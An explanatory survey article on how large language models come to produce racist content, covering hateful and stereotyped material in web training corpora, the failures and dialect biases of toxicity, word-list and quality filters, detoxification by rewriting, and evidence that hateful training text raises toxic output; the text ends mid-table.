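# Racist content from large language models: where it comes from and the forms it takes

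## What it means to call racist output a hazard

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models, as do many tools that translate, summarise documents, answer customers or sort job applications. Developers train the models on enormous collections of human writing, much of it from the internet. This writing includes racial slurs, stereotypes and discredited theories about inferior races, and a model can repeat them. It can also favour one job applicant over another because of a name that suggests a race, without using offensive words.

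Racist output is text that demeans people because of their race or helps others treat them worse for it. In safety engineering, a hazard is something that can lead to harm, so a model's tendency to produce such text is a hazard. Whether that tendency does lead to harm, how often and how badly depends on how people build the model and what they use it for.

### How developers build a model and people use it

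Developers and the workers they hire start building a model by collecting text, cleaning it, removing duplicates and often running filters to take out harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. Racist content gets in at this stage when hateful or stereotyped text survives the filters. Gaps in the data also matter, because if a group has written little of the collected text, the model learns about that group mostly from what other people wrote.

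Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in the collected text. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, set out the mathematics. The probability that a model assigns to a text of three tokens is the product of three predictions:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

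The last factor is the probability of the third token given the first two, and a longer text has more factors. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make a batch of text more probable. The procedure is the same whether the text is a cake recipe or a racist pamphlet. The result of this training is a base model.

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. So it is useful to ask how probable a racist sentence is after a given prompt. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000. A tester who tries the prompt fifty times will almost certainly never see the sentence, but a service that receives the prompt a million times will produce it about a hundred times.

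Developers then make the base model more useful through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and reward responses that people or automated checks rate highly. They can use this stage to make racist output rarer, but it can also introduce racism, because the people who write the examples and rate the responses have their own prejudices and blind spots. Some of the examples now come from other models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and it may pick up the teacher's stereotypes along with its skills.

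The finished model goes into a product with a chat window, perhaps a web search, and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. In that product, the model receives much more than the user's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages, and tool messages, which contain material such as the text of a web page. Any of these can introduce racist content. For example, a user can ask for a racist joke, a developer can tell a recruitment assistant to prefer people who "fit the neighbourhood", or a search can return a white-supremacist website.

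OpenAI's Model Spec ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Tool messages have no authority, so by default the model should ignore instructions it finds on a web page. This ranking applies only to instructions, so a false claim about a racial group can still pass from the page into the model's summary without violating it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

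### Hazard, harm and risk

Writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf takes the definitions from system safety engineering, which is used to assess the safety of aircraft and other critical machinery. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to harm health, life, assets or the environment. Risk is an assessment of that hazard based on the likelihood and severity of the harm.

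*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses a swimming pool as one of its analogies for the same terms. The pool is the hazard, and a non-swimmer drowning in it is the harm. Knowing that the pool exists is not enough to judge the risk. A locked fence lowers the likelihood that a small child falls in, but not the severity of the harm, since a child who climbs the fence can still drown.

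The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard slightly differently, as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Khlaaf's "condition" fits racist output better because the model's tendency to produce it exists before anybody types a prompt, much as the pool is there when nobody is swimming.

Khlaaf grades each hazard for severity and frequency, then multiplies the two grades to get the risk. A modest harm that happens constantly can therefore outrank a grave one that almost never happens. It also means that nobody can determine the risk from the model alone. Khlaaf points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and no one tries to certify vehicles in general for every purpose. A general-purpose language model is closer to "vehicles in general" than to a particular aircraft design, so Khlaaf wants a separate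 risk assessment for each intended use. Derczynski and colleagues reach the same position using the example of false claims, which may pose a high risk when someone asks for political information and a low risk when someone is writing fiction.

Another reason to start from hazards rather than malfunctions is that an engineer who looks only for malfunctions will miss the harm a system causes when it works as intended. Many AI developers treat a system as safe if it does what its designers intended. Khlaaf objects that safety engineering is concerned with harm to others, including harm that occurs when a system meets its specification perfectly. Weidinger and colleagues observe that a language model that does very well at its training objective, mirroring the text it learned from, will also mirror the injustices in that text.

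### The same sentence in two places

In an invented example, a history teacher asks a chatbot for a one-line rejection that a Black applicant might have received from an American bank in 1950. The chatbot replies, "We do not place people of your race in positions of trust," and adds that such refusals were then legal in most states. The class reads the line as evidence of how employers behaved, which improves the lesson.

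Suppose a bank today uses a language model to answer job applications. The model drafts that same sentence as a reply to a Black applicant, and the bank's software sends it before anyone reads it. The applicant has lost a chance at a job and been insulted, and the bank has probably broken the law.

The words are identical, so the difference must come from their context. In the classroom, the sentence is an example, and everyone knows whose view it represents. In the email, the bank asserts it to a person it describes, and acts on it. Derczynski and colleagues recommend recording this kind of context on "risk cards", short forms that state who a given output can hurt, how, and what must happen before it does. They list five parties who may be at risk: the company that provides the model, the developers who work with it, the people who read the text, whoever publishes it, and outside groups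 whom the text describes, who may never learn that it exists.

In their card for hate speech, the publisher's legal exposure depends on publication without a disavowal, but the harm to readers and to the targeted group is intrinsic to the text. Treating the harm as intrinsic seems right for speech that attacks a group, but too strong for a quotation in a history lesson. Even so, a Black pupil may well find the quotation painful to read, and a careful teacher would allow for that.

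### Toxicity, statistical bias and quotation

Developers often measure "toxicity", which is different from racism. A toxicity score is an automatic classifier's estimate of how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. Toxic language has no agreed definition, but Weidinger and colleagues note that definitions usually cover profanity, insults, threats and sexually explicit content, as well as attacks on a person's identity. Plenty of toxic text therefore has nothing to do with race. A lot of racist text also isn't toxic in this sense, including the bank's sentence, which is politely worded and contains no swear words.

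Some stereotyping shows up only across many samples of a model's output. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that links passive verbs with female names more often than with male ones, even though no single sentence is objectionable. A racial equivalent would be a story generator whose surgeons are always white. A classifier that scores one story at a time would miss this pattern.

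The scores can also be too high. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which toxicity detectors disproportionately flagged harmless text from marginalised groups, especially text in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A developer who used such a detector to filter a model's output could silence some of the people the filter was meant to protect.

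"Bias" causes a different muddle, because the word has two technical meanings. In statistics, bias is a gap between a model's predictions and the truth. In social research on technology, it means a skew that leads to unjust treatment of people by race, sex, age or some other trait. The two can come apart completely. Imagine a collection of news stories in which nine out of ten mentions of some ethnic group concern crime. A model that associates the group with crime nine times out of ten has predicted its training text without error, and it has reproduced a stereotype with equal fidelity. A weather model that always forecasts too much rain has the opposite profile. Social bias is also much wider than racism, so a general "bias" score may say more about gender than about race. (Models can do worse than copy, too: Weidinger and colleagues describe "bias amplification", in which a model exaggerates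 a small skew in its data.)

The last confusion is between racist speech and speech about racism. Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that a group is greedy uses the stereotype, while someone who writes that this charge goes back to medieval prejudice mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether software could distinguish the two. They paired each of a set of hateful statements with a human expert's reply that rebutted it and echoed some of its wording. Then they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models long since replaced by newer ones, to sort the texts.

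GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies, and made the opposite mistake with about 4% of the hateful statements. Gligorić and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which the software had to decide whether each text was hate speech:

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 (the ChatGPT version) | 11% | 22% |
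| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |

Perspective is a widely used automatic classifier. The margins of error are about five to nine percentage points, so small differences between the rows mean little, and the models are too old for the figures to describe current ones. The finding about what caused the errors is more lasting. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misread as use and under 5% of those it had read correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors.

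A filter with these weaknesses could block the teacher's answer, which names a race and repeats a racist refusal, and let a politely worded racist refusal through. Training models to avoid the subject is not the remedy either. Weidinger and colleagues warn that an assistant that doesn't answer questions about the Holocaust would help to erase shared knowledge of it. Quoted racist content can still do harm, since a user can ask for a "historical example" of an insult and then send it to a neighbour. The hazard depends on whether somebody asserts the racist content, directs it at a person, or acts on it.

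### Why sources bear on likelihood and forms on severity

The sources of racist output include hateful training text and bad instructions, and its forms range from a passing slight to a routine that disadvantages a whole racial group. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for AI risks in general in *The AI Risk Repository*. They classified 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents both by cause and by kind of harm. Their classification by harm separates unfair discrimination, exposure to toxic content, and unequal performance across groups.

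The source of racist output mainly affects how likely it is. If more hateful text remains in the training data, racist continuations can become more probable, and the bank's racist email can go out more often. But the harm to the applicant who opens it is the same whether the sentence came from an old forum post in the training data or a web page the system retrieved a minute earlier.

The form, by contrast, determines much of what people can lose. An openly racist email reaches one applicant, who can see what happened, keep a copy and complain. If the bank's software instead gives slightly lower rankings to every applicant with a typically Black name, far more people may miss out on a job, and none of them will see a racist sentence. Severity depends on how many people the output affects, what they lose and whether they can challenge it.

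Likelihood and severity can't be separated completely. The source of racist output can influence its form, since gaps in the training data are more likely to produce poor service for a group than slurs against it. The form can also affect likelihood, since a covert form gets past filters that would catch an overt one and is therefore more likely to reach somebody. The two are still worth considering separately because they require different evidence. Estimating likelihood requires testing how often a particular model, in a particular product, produces the output, while estimating severity requires finding out what happens to the people subjected to it.

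Evidence on both likelihood and severity is limited. Slattery and colleagues didn't record either for the risks in their collection, and they identify both as work the field still needs to do. Khlaaf regards determining the probability of failures in AI systems as an open problem, because developers design the learning process but the model's knowledge and behavior come from its pretraining data.

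## Racist and biased material in training text, and what filters remove

Developers take most pretraining text from the web, and many start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that automated software collects monthly. They usually filter it first. C4, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 edition, and the newer and much larger FineWeb are both filtered versions. Anyone can download them, so researchers can check what they contain. Three faults in such collections are relevant to racism: hateful text, ordinary text that carries stereotypes, and a lack of text by or about a group.

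### Three faults in training text

Hateful text is the easiest to recognise. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched part of Common Crawl for *What's in the Box?* and found racial slurs, debates about racial supremacy and a line calling Jews demonic.

Ordinary text can carry a stereotype without containing a single hateful sentence. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Near "Jewish", 73.2% of those words were positive, and near "Arab" only 65.7%. A news report about a war in an Arab country needn't be racist, but millions of such reports tie the word "Arab" to bad news. The gap also depended on who was writing. It shrank to 4.5 percentage points in articles from the New York Times and vanished in articles from Al Jazeera. (A question-answering model built on C4 showed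 the same preference, though Dodge and colleagues didn't establish that the text caused it.)

Training text underrepresents some countries and languages. For every 10,000 pages in C4 hosted in the United States, Dodge and colleagues found about 340 hosted in India and three in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in the United States. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) lists Amharic, Cherokee and Haitian Creole among the languages with almost no training text. The text that does exist in such languages is often mistranslated or comes from a narrow range of sources, such as religious texts and Wikipedia.

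Deleting pages can reduce the hateful text in training data, but it does little about a stereotype spread thinly across millions of respectable articles. It also makes gaps in the data worse if the deleted pages come disproportionately from one group.

### How much hateful text there is

Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of the files in the late-2020 edition of Common Crawl, which gave them 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They ran three detectors on them. HateSonar is a simple statistical classifier trained on text from web forums and Twitter, DELIMIT is a neural network trained on text from social media, and the third is a list of terms from Hatebase, a database of hate speech.

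| Detector | Share of pages flagged |
|---|---|
| HateSonar | 4.02% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% |
| Word list, at least 1 listed term | 17.78% |
| Word list, at least 3 listed terms | 6.38% |
| Word list, at least 10 listed terms | 1.16% |

Because word lists raise many false alarms, Luccioni and Viviano counted a page only if it contained three or more listed terms. With a threshold of one term, their estimate would have been nearly three times as high, and with ten it would have been about 1%.

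The three detectors flagged different kinds of content, so their similar figures, from 4% to 6%, do not confirm one another. The word list picked up slurs. HateSonar also caught racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

Four years later, in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) reported a figure for Common Crawl some twenty to thirty times lower. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to classify 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. For each of five kinds of harm, the model labelled each page safe, "topical" (it discusses the harm) or "toxic" (it promotes the harm).

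| Corpus | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence | Promotes any of the five harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Part of the difference from the 2021 estimates is a matter of definition. A historian's page about lynching that quotes three slurs counts as hate on a word list, whereas Mendu and colleagues would file it under discussion. But this can't be the whole explanation, because promotion and discussion together come to only 1.4% of Common Crawl. The detectors differ as well. HateSonar and DELIMIT learned mostly from short posts, and a long web page gives them many more chances to find something that resembles hate. GPT-4 Omni, for its part, missed things. On a hand-labelled test set, 73% of the pages it put in the hate and violence category belonged there, and it found 61% of those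 that did. Pages that merely reported a hateful incident caused much of the trouble. (The test set deliberately covered every kind of harm, so nobody can use these percentages directly to correct the table.)

None of these numbers measures racism. "Hate and violence" includes harassment campaigns and support for terrorism, and the 2021 detectors also flag misogyny and homophobia. An essay in the style of nineteenth-century race science might well be counted under the separate category for ideological harm, which also covers false claims about vaccines.

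The small percentages for C4 and FineWeb still represent many pages. C4 has about 365 million pages, so 0.3% is more than a million pages promoting hate or violence, and these remained after the corpus was filtered for offensive words.

Both studies worked from samples, which can miss a rare but concentrated cluster of hateful pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) show in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* that sampling is no longer technically necessary. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of French, German, Swiss German and Italian text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus, and every search took less than two seconds. An auditor can use such an index to find the occurrences of a slur in context. This works much better for slurs than for stereotypes, because the auditor has to know which words to look up.

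### How the main filters work and where they fail

The simplest filter is a word list. C4's developers deleted every page containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues released C4 with and without this step and found that the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. They also sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

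The list also misses racist text that contains none of the listed words, which includes most polite racism. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all. Developers still use them. *From Data to Device* (2026), which documents a German-language model for phones, describes filtering profane pages with rules and lists of terms.

A toxicity classifier, which can in principle take account of context, gives each text a score, and the developer deletes texts that score above a chosen threshold. Classifiers differ in what they flag as toxic. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran three of them on the same sentences from Common Crawl. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier behind Dolma, an open training corpus, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the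 Dolma classifier did, so a developer who swapped one for the other would delete a similar amount of text, but most of it would be different.

Quality classifiers are meant to select good pages rather than detect harmful ones. A developer trains one to distinguish a small set of good documents, often from Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, then scores the whole corpus and keeps the highest-scoring pages, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that such classifiers keep most harmful text. Their Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90.5% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. (The text of their 2025 preprint gives 93.5%; its table has the lower figure.) A second classifier, which took its good documents from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to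 and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. Both classifiers therefore increased the share of harmful sentences in the text, the second by about a quarter.

Luccioni and Viviano had seen something similar with an older method, which ranks pages by how closely they resemble high-quality text such as Wikipedia. DELIMIT flagged hate in 5.77% of the best-ranked third of pages and 5.66% of the worst. HateSonar found less hate in the best third than in the worst, 3.47% against 5.09%, but the method worked far better on pornography than on hate by either measure. This makes sense if the classifier is responding to style, since a racist essay in tidy paragraphs looks a lot like an encyclopaedia article. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* and found that reformatting low-quality pages in the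 style of Wikipedia alone got some of them past the classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb.

URL blocklists remove pages by web address, without reading them. A common one is UT1, which schools use to control internet access. People and automated programs update it several times a week, and it has separate lists for subjects such as gambling and pornography. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using the adult list, which has about 3.7 million entries, to deal with sexual content. That list doesn't cover a racist news site with no pornography. Blocking a whole site also removes its harmless pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extended UT1 with sites where banned expressions were common. It acknowledges that the list contains many harmless websites, but accepts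 this to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained model. If developers set a more lenient threshold for blocking sites, hateful threads on large general-purpose forums will get through.

### What happened to African American English

Word lists remove more of some groups' writing than others'. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 before and after word-list filtering, using a classifier that estimates a text's dialect. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to US census data on race. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in what the classifier calls Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

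The list contains a reclaimed form of a racial slur. Black speakers can use it among themselves with much less offence than a white speaker would cause, but a filter that checks single words cannot account for who is speaking. Naming a racial group was less likely to get a page removed. Among the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to lead to removal. The racial skew in what was removed came mainly from how people wrote, rather than from mentions of racial groups.

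In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect classifier to measure how much African American English remains in 12 open corpora. The share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering. C4 had 0.07%. FineWeb-Edu, which they treated as a baseline because it keeps only educational pages, had 0.0009%, or nine documents in a million. All of these shares are far below the Black share of the US population, though not all Black Americans speak the dialect and many who do don't use it online.

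Even these figures are probably too high. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to read texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts labelled with low confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the classifier can also miss dialect passages in longer documents written in standard English, so the true share is uncertain.

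The African American English that survives filtering often represents the dialect poorly. In the filtered version of C4, the readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have been written by a human. The rest included forum posts and posts from corporate social media accounts, one of which urged customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled as African American English overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which differ from the way most people talk to a chatbot. The readers also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly ever agreed on which ones, so that number deserves little weight. Some texts got past the word list because the writer had misspelled a swear word or replaced some of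 its letters with asterisks.

A corpus can have too little writing by Black Americans and too many imitations of it. A model trained on such text will learn African American English partly from caricatures.

Newer filters don't solve this. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages, and 13 were more likely to keep White-aligned English than African American English. Within African American English, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics and tweets, but the web has few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. They also warn against simply collecting more text, because doing so without the writers' consent could expose their private lives.

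### Which people the filters remove

Dialect is one way to see who loses out. Stranisci and Hardmeier tried another, by tracking the names of real people. They took five samples of about 100,000 documents each from the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, found the people named in them and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and measured the percentage of mentions that disappeared:

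| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
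| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the five filters that look for harmful content removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men of the same origin, except that Perspective treated post-colonial men and women alike. Much of this difference comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. The two quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women.

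The results by origin are mixed. The C4 word list removed mentions of Western people at higher rates than mentions of post-colonial people of the same gender, the Hatebase list did the reverse, and the classifiers barely distinguished between Western and post-colonial men. The Hatebase result bears most on racism. The terms that list matched most often included "married to", as well as "slave" and "blacks", which are common in histories of slavery and journalism about race. However, the list removed only 0.9% of about 5,300 mentions of post-colonial women, or fewer than 50 mentions per sample.

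The study also covers only people notable enough to have an entry in Wikidata, so it can't show what happens to text about ordinary people or about groups as a whole. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by including words for gender and nationality. Among sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 99.3% and the Dolma classifier 8.1%. These rates show which filter was responsible, but not how much text about Central Americans would be removed from a corpus.

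In the same study, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept was about the hostile reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. The 88.5% isn't a general error rate, because there were only two readers and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. All the filters also let through 2,948 sentences that an automated safety model placed in its category for toxic content and harmful portrayals of groups.

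### Rewriting toxic passages

Deleting a toxic page also removes anything useful on it, so Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, instructed a language model to rewrite toxic passages without the toxicity. As it wrote, a smaller model they had trained on hate speech also predicted each next token. The method lowered the scores of tokens that the hate-speech model favoured more strongly than the main model did. When the two models' predictions diverged more, it penalised more tokens and applied a heavier penalty.

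The method then produced several versions of each passage and kept the one with the highest score:

score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

Toxicity here is a classifier's estimate between 0 and 1, similarity measures how close the new version's meaning is to the original's, and λ (0.5 in the main experiment) sets the balance between them.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a dataset of hate speech in this way and gave four existing models further training on the result. They then had each model continue a set of prompts 25 times. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, for prompts about the kinds of hatred that the rewriting had covered, including racism:

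| Model | Original model | Best rival method | After training on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

These reductions were large, but they made the models worse in other ways. GPT2-XL's output became much more repetitive, with the proportion of distinct word pairs falling from 0.43 to 0.22. All four models wrote less fluently by an automatic measure, and their accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by about one to four percentage points.

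It is less clear that the method would work for pretraining, the use Shao and colleagues intend. They didn't train a model from scratch on a rewritten corpus or compare rewriting with deleting the same passages. The models they used are also old and small.

The score also creates a problem specific to racism, because a version scores higher when it stays close to the original's meaning. That works well for a harmless opinion with an insult attached, but if a passage argues that one race is less intelligent than another, a faithful rewrite will make the same argument in politer words, and a toxicity classifier may well rate it as non-toxic. Shao and colleagues also report that rewriting removed non-standard spellings along with toxic vocabulary. In a corpus that includes African American English, rewriting could keep pages that a word list would have deleted but erase the dialect from them.

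### What developers disclose

Almost everything above concerns corpora anyone can download. To find out what other developers do, Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English-language models and training datasets. Developers of the earliest models, such as Google's BERT, trained them on sources like Wikipedia and books and didn't filter for harmful content. Later, some developers described their filters in detail and released the data, as with C4. More recently, most have disclosed less. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a method for filtering harmful text from pretraining data in the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, for example. In its report on Gemma, Google mentions heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content", but doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the process. Dolma and RefinedWeb are among the exceptions, and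 Dolma's developers also checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

The models in that survey date from 2024 or earlier, but there is little sign of a reversal since. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the origins of pretraining data as often "complex, layered, and opaque". Deas and colleagues couldn't examine the text used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included open corpora designed to imitate commercial ones, though only the companies know how good the imitation is.

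## How training on hateful text raises the chance of racist output

Pretraining raises the probability a model assigns to all the text it is trained on, so hateful pages left after filtering make racist continuations more probable. The increase for a given prompt depends on how often such continuations follow the same words in the training data.

### Why the best-fitting model copies frequencies

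The number that pretraining tries to reduce is called the loss. For a text x of n tokens, Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, give the standard formula, which comes to this:

L(x) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A token in the training text adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1. The lower the probability, the more the token adds, and the amount becomes very large as the probability approaches zero.

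Suppose a phrase occurs N times in the training text and a demeaning continuation follows it k times. If the model gives that continuation the probability q, its total loss on this choice is:

loss(q) = −k log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

Raising q shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at k/q = (N − k)/(1 − q). Solving this gives q = k/N, so the best-fitting probability is the frequency in the data.

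If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training text and 10 of those occurrences have a demeaning continuation, the model's average loss is lowest when it assigns such continuations a probability of 1%. The loss is then 0.056 per occurrence (in natural logarithms). It rises to 0.070 if the model assigns 0.1% and to 0.081 if it assigns 5%. At zero the loss is infinite, because the demeaning continuations did occur. Nothing in the training objective lets a model learn the ordinary continuations of a phrase and skip the demeaning ones.

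### A worked example

Now add a hateful source to the same invented phrase:

| Source | Occurrences of the phrase | Demeaning continuations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Hateful text | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both together | 1,100 | 70 | 6.4% |

The hateful source supplies only one in eleven occurrences, but it raises the best-fitting probability of a demeaning continuation more than sixfold. If a tester samples 25 continuations, the chance of seeing at least one demeaning one is 22% for the model trained on ordinary text alone and 81% for the model also trained on the hateful source.

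The 6.4% applies only when the prompt gives no hint of which source it resembles, and most prompts do give one. Slang, an earlier insult or the layout of a forum thread all make some continuations more likely than others. If h is the probability that a text like the prompt comes from the hateful source, the best prediction is:

q = h × 60% + (1 − h) × 1%

If the prompt gives no hint, h is 1/11 and q is 6.4%. A prompt that reads like an encyclopaedia might lower h to 1% and q to 1.6%. One that reads like a racist forum might raise h to 90% and q to 54%. The same model can therefore produce very little racist text in one test and a lot in another, depending on the prompts.

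In the same example, a filter that deletes 90 of the 100 hateful occurrences lowers the no-hint probability to 16/1,010, or 1.6%. A filter that deletes half the ordinary occurrences and none of the hateful ones raises it to 65/600, or 10.8%. Even a filter that removes every hateful page leaves a probability of 1%, which comes from the ordinary text.

Real models are more complicated than this because they use the same parameters for many similar contexts, rather than keeping a tally for each phrase. An association a model learns from one phrase can therefore spread to phrases that never appeared in hateful text. Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

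Models' preferences for stereotypes seem to follow how often groups and descriptions appear together in their training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as calling Italians lazy or diligent. For each pair, they measured how much more often the group's name appeared near each description in the model's training text than chance would predict. They then checked which sentence the model found more probable. The stronger the stereotyped association in the text, the more the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training began but statistically significant by 2,000 steps in both models they examined this way, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was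 still acquiring basic language skills, and most of it remained after later training.

Those counts cover all text, hateful or not. To isolate the effect of hateful text, researchers have to change how much of it is in a model's training data.

### Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

The best-known early measurements come from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They cut about 100,000 sentences from web pages in half, gave the first halves to five models, sampled 25 continuations of each, and scored the results with Perspective, the toxicity classifier described earlier. Even for the roughly 77,000 prompts that were themselves non-toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic was 48% for GPT-2, 50% for GPT-3 and 60% for GPT-1. These figures are out of date, because they describe OpenAI models from 2018 to 2020 without the safety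 training that chatbots now receive. The chance that any single continuation was toxic was also much lower. If every prompt were equally risky, 48% over 25 continuations would mean about 2.6% for each one.

Gehman and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-2's training text, which came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective rated 4.3% of these pages as toxic. At least 40,000 pages had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

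That is only an association, but they also ran an experiment. They gave GPT-2 further training on either toxic or non-toxic web pages and repeated the test:

| Model | Toxic at least once, harmless prompt | Toxic at least once, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 48% | 33% |
| After more non-toxic text | 23% | 9% |
| After more toxic text | 77% | 93% |

The same model's rate rose or fell depending on the text it was trained on, which is good evidence that the text caused the difference. The 23% rate also suggests that adding clean text late in training doesn't cancel what a model learned earlier. Blocking a list of offensive words from the output had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate only from 48% to 43%.

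Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one set of experiments, they started from a version of C4 without its word-list filter and removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold. They also trained a model on C4 with the *least* toxic documents removed.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic at least once in 25, harmless prompt | Average toxicity rate, prompts about gender, race or religion | Change in ability to identify toxicity |
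|---|---|---|---|---|
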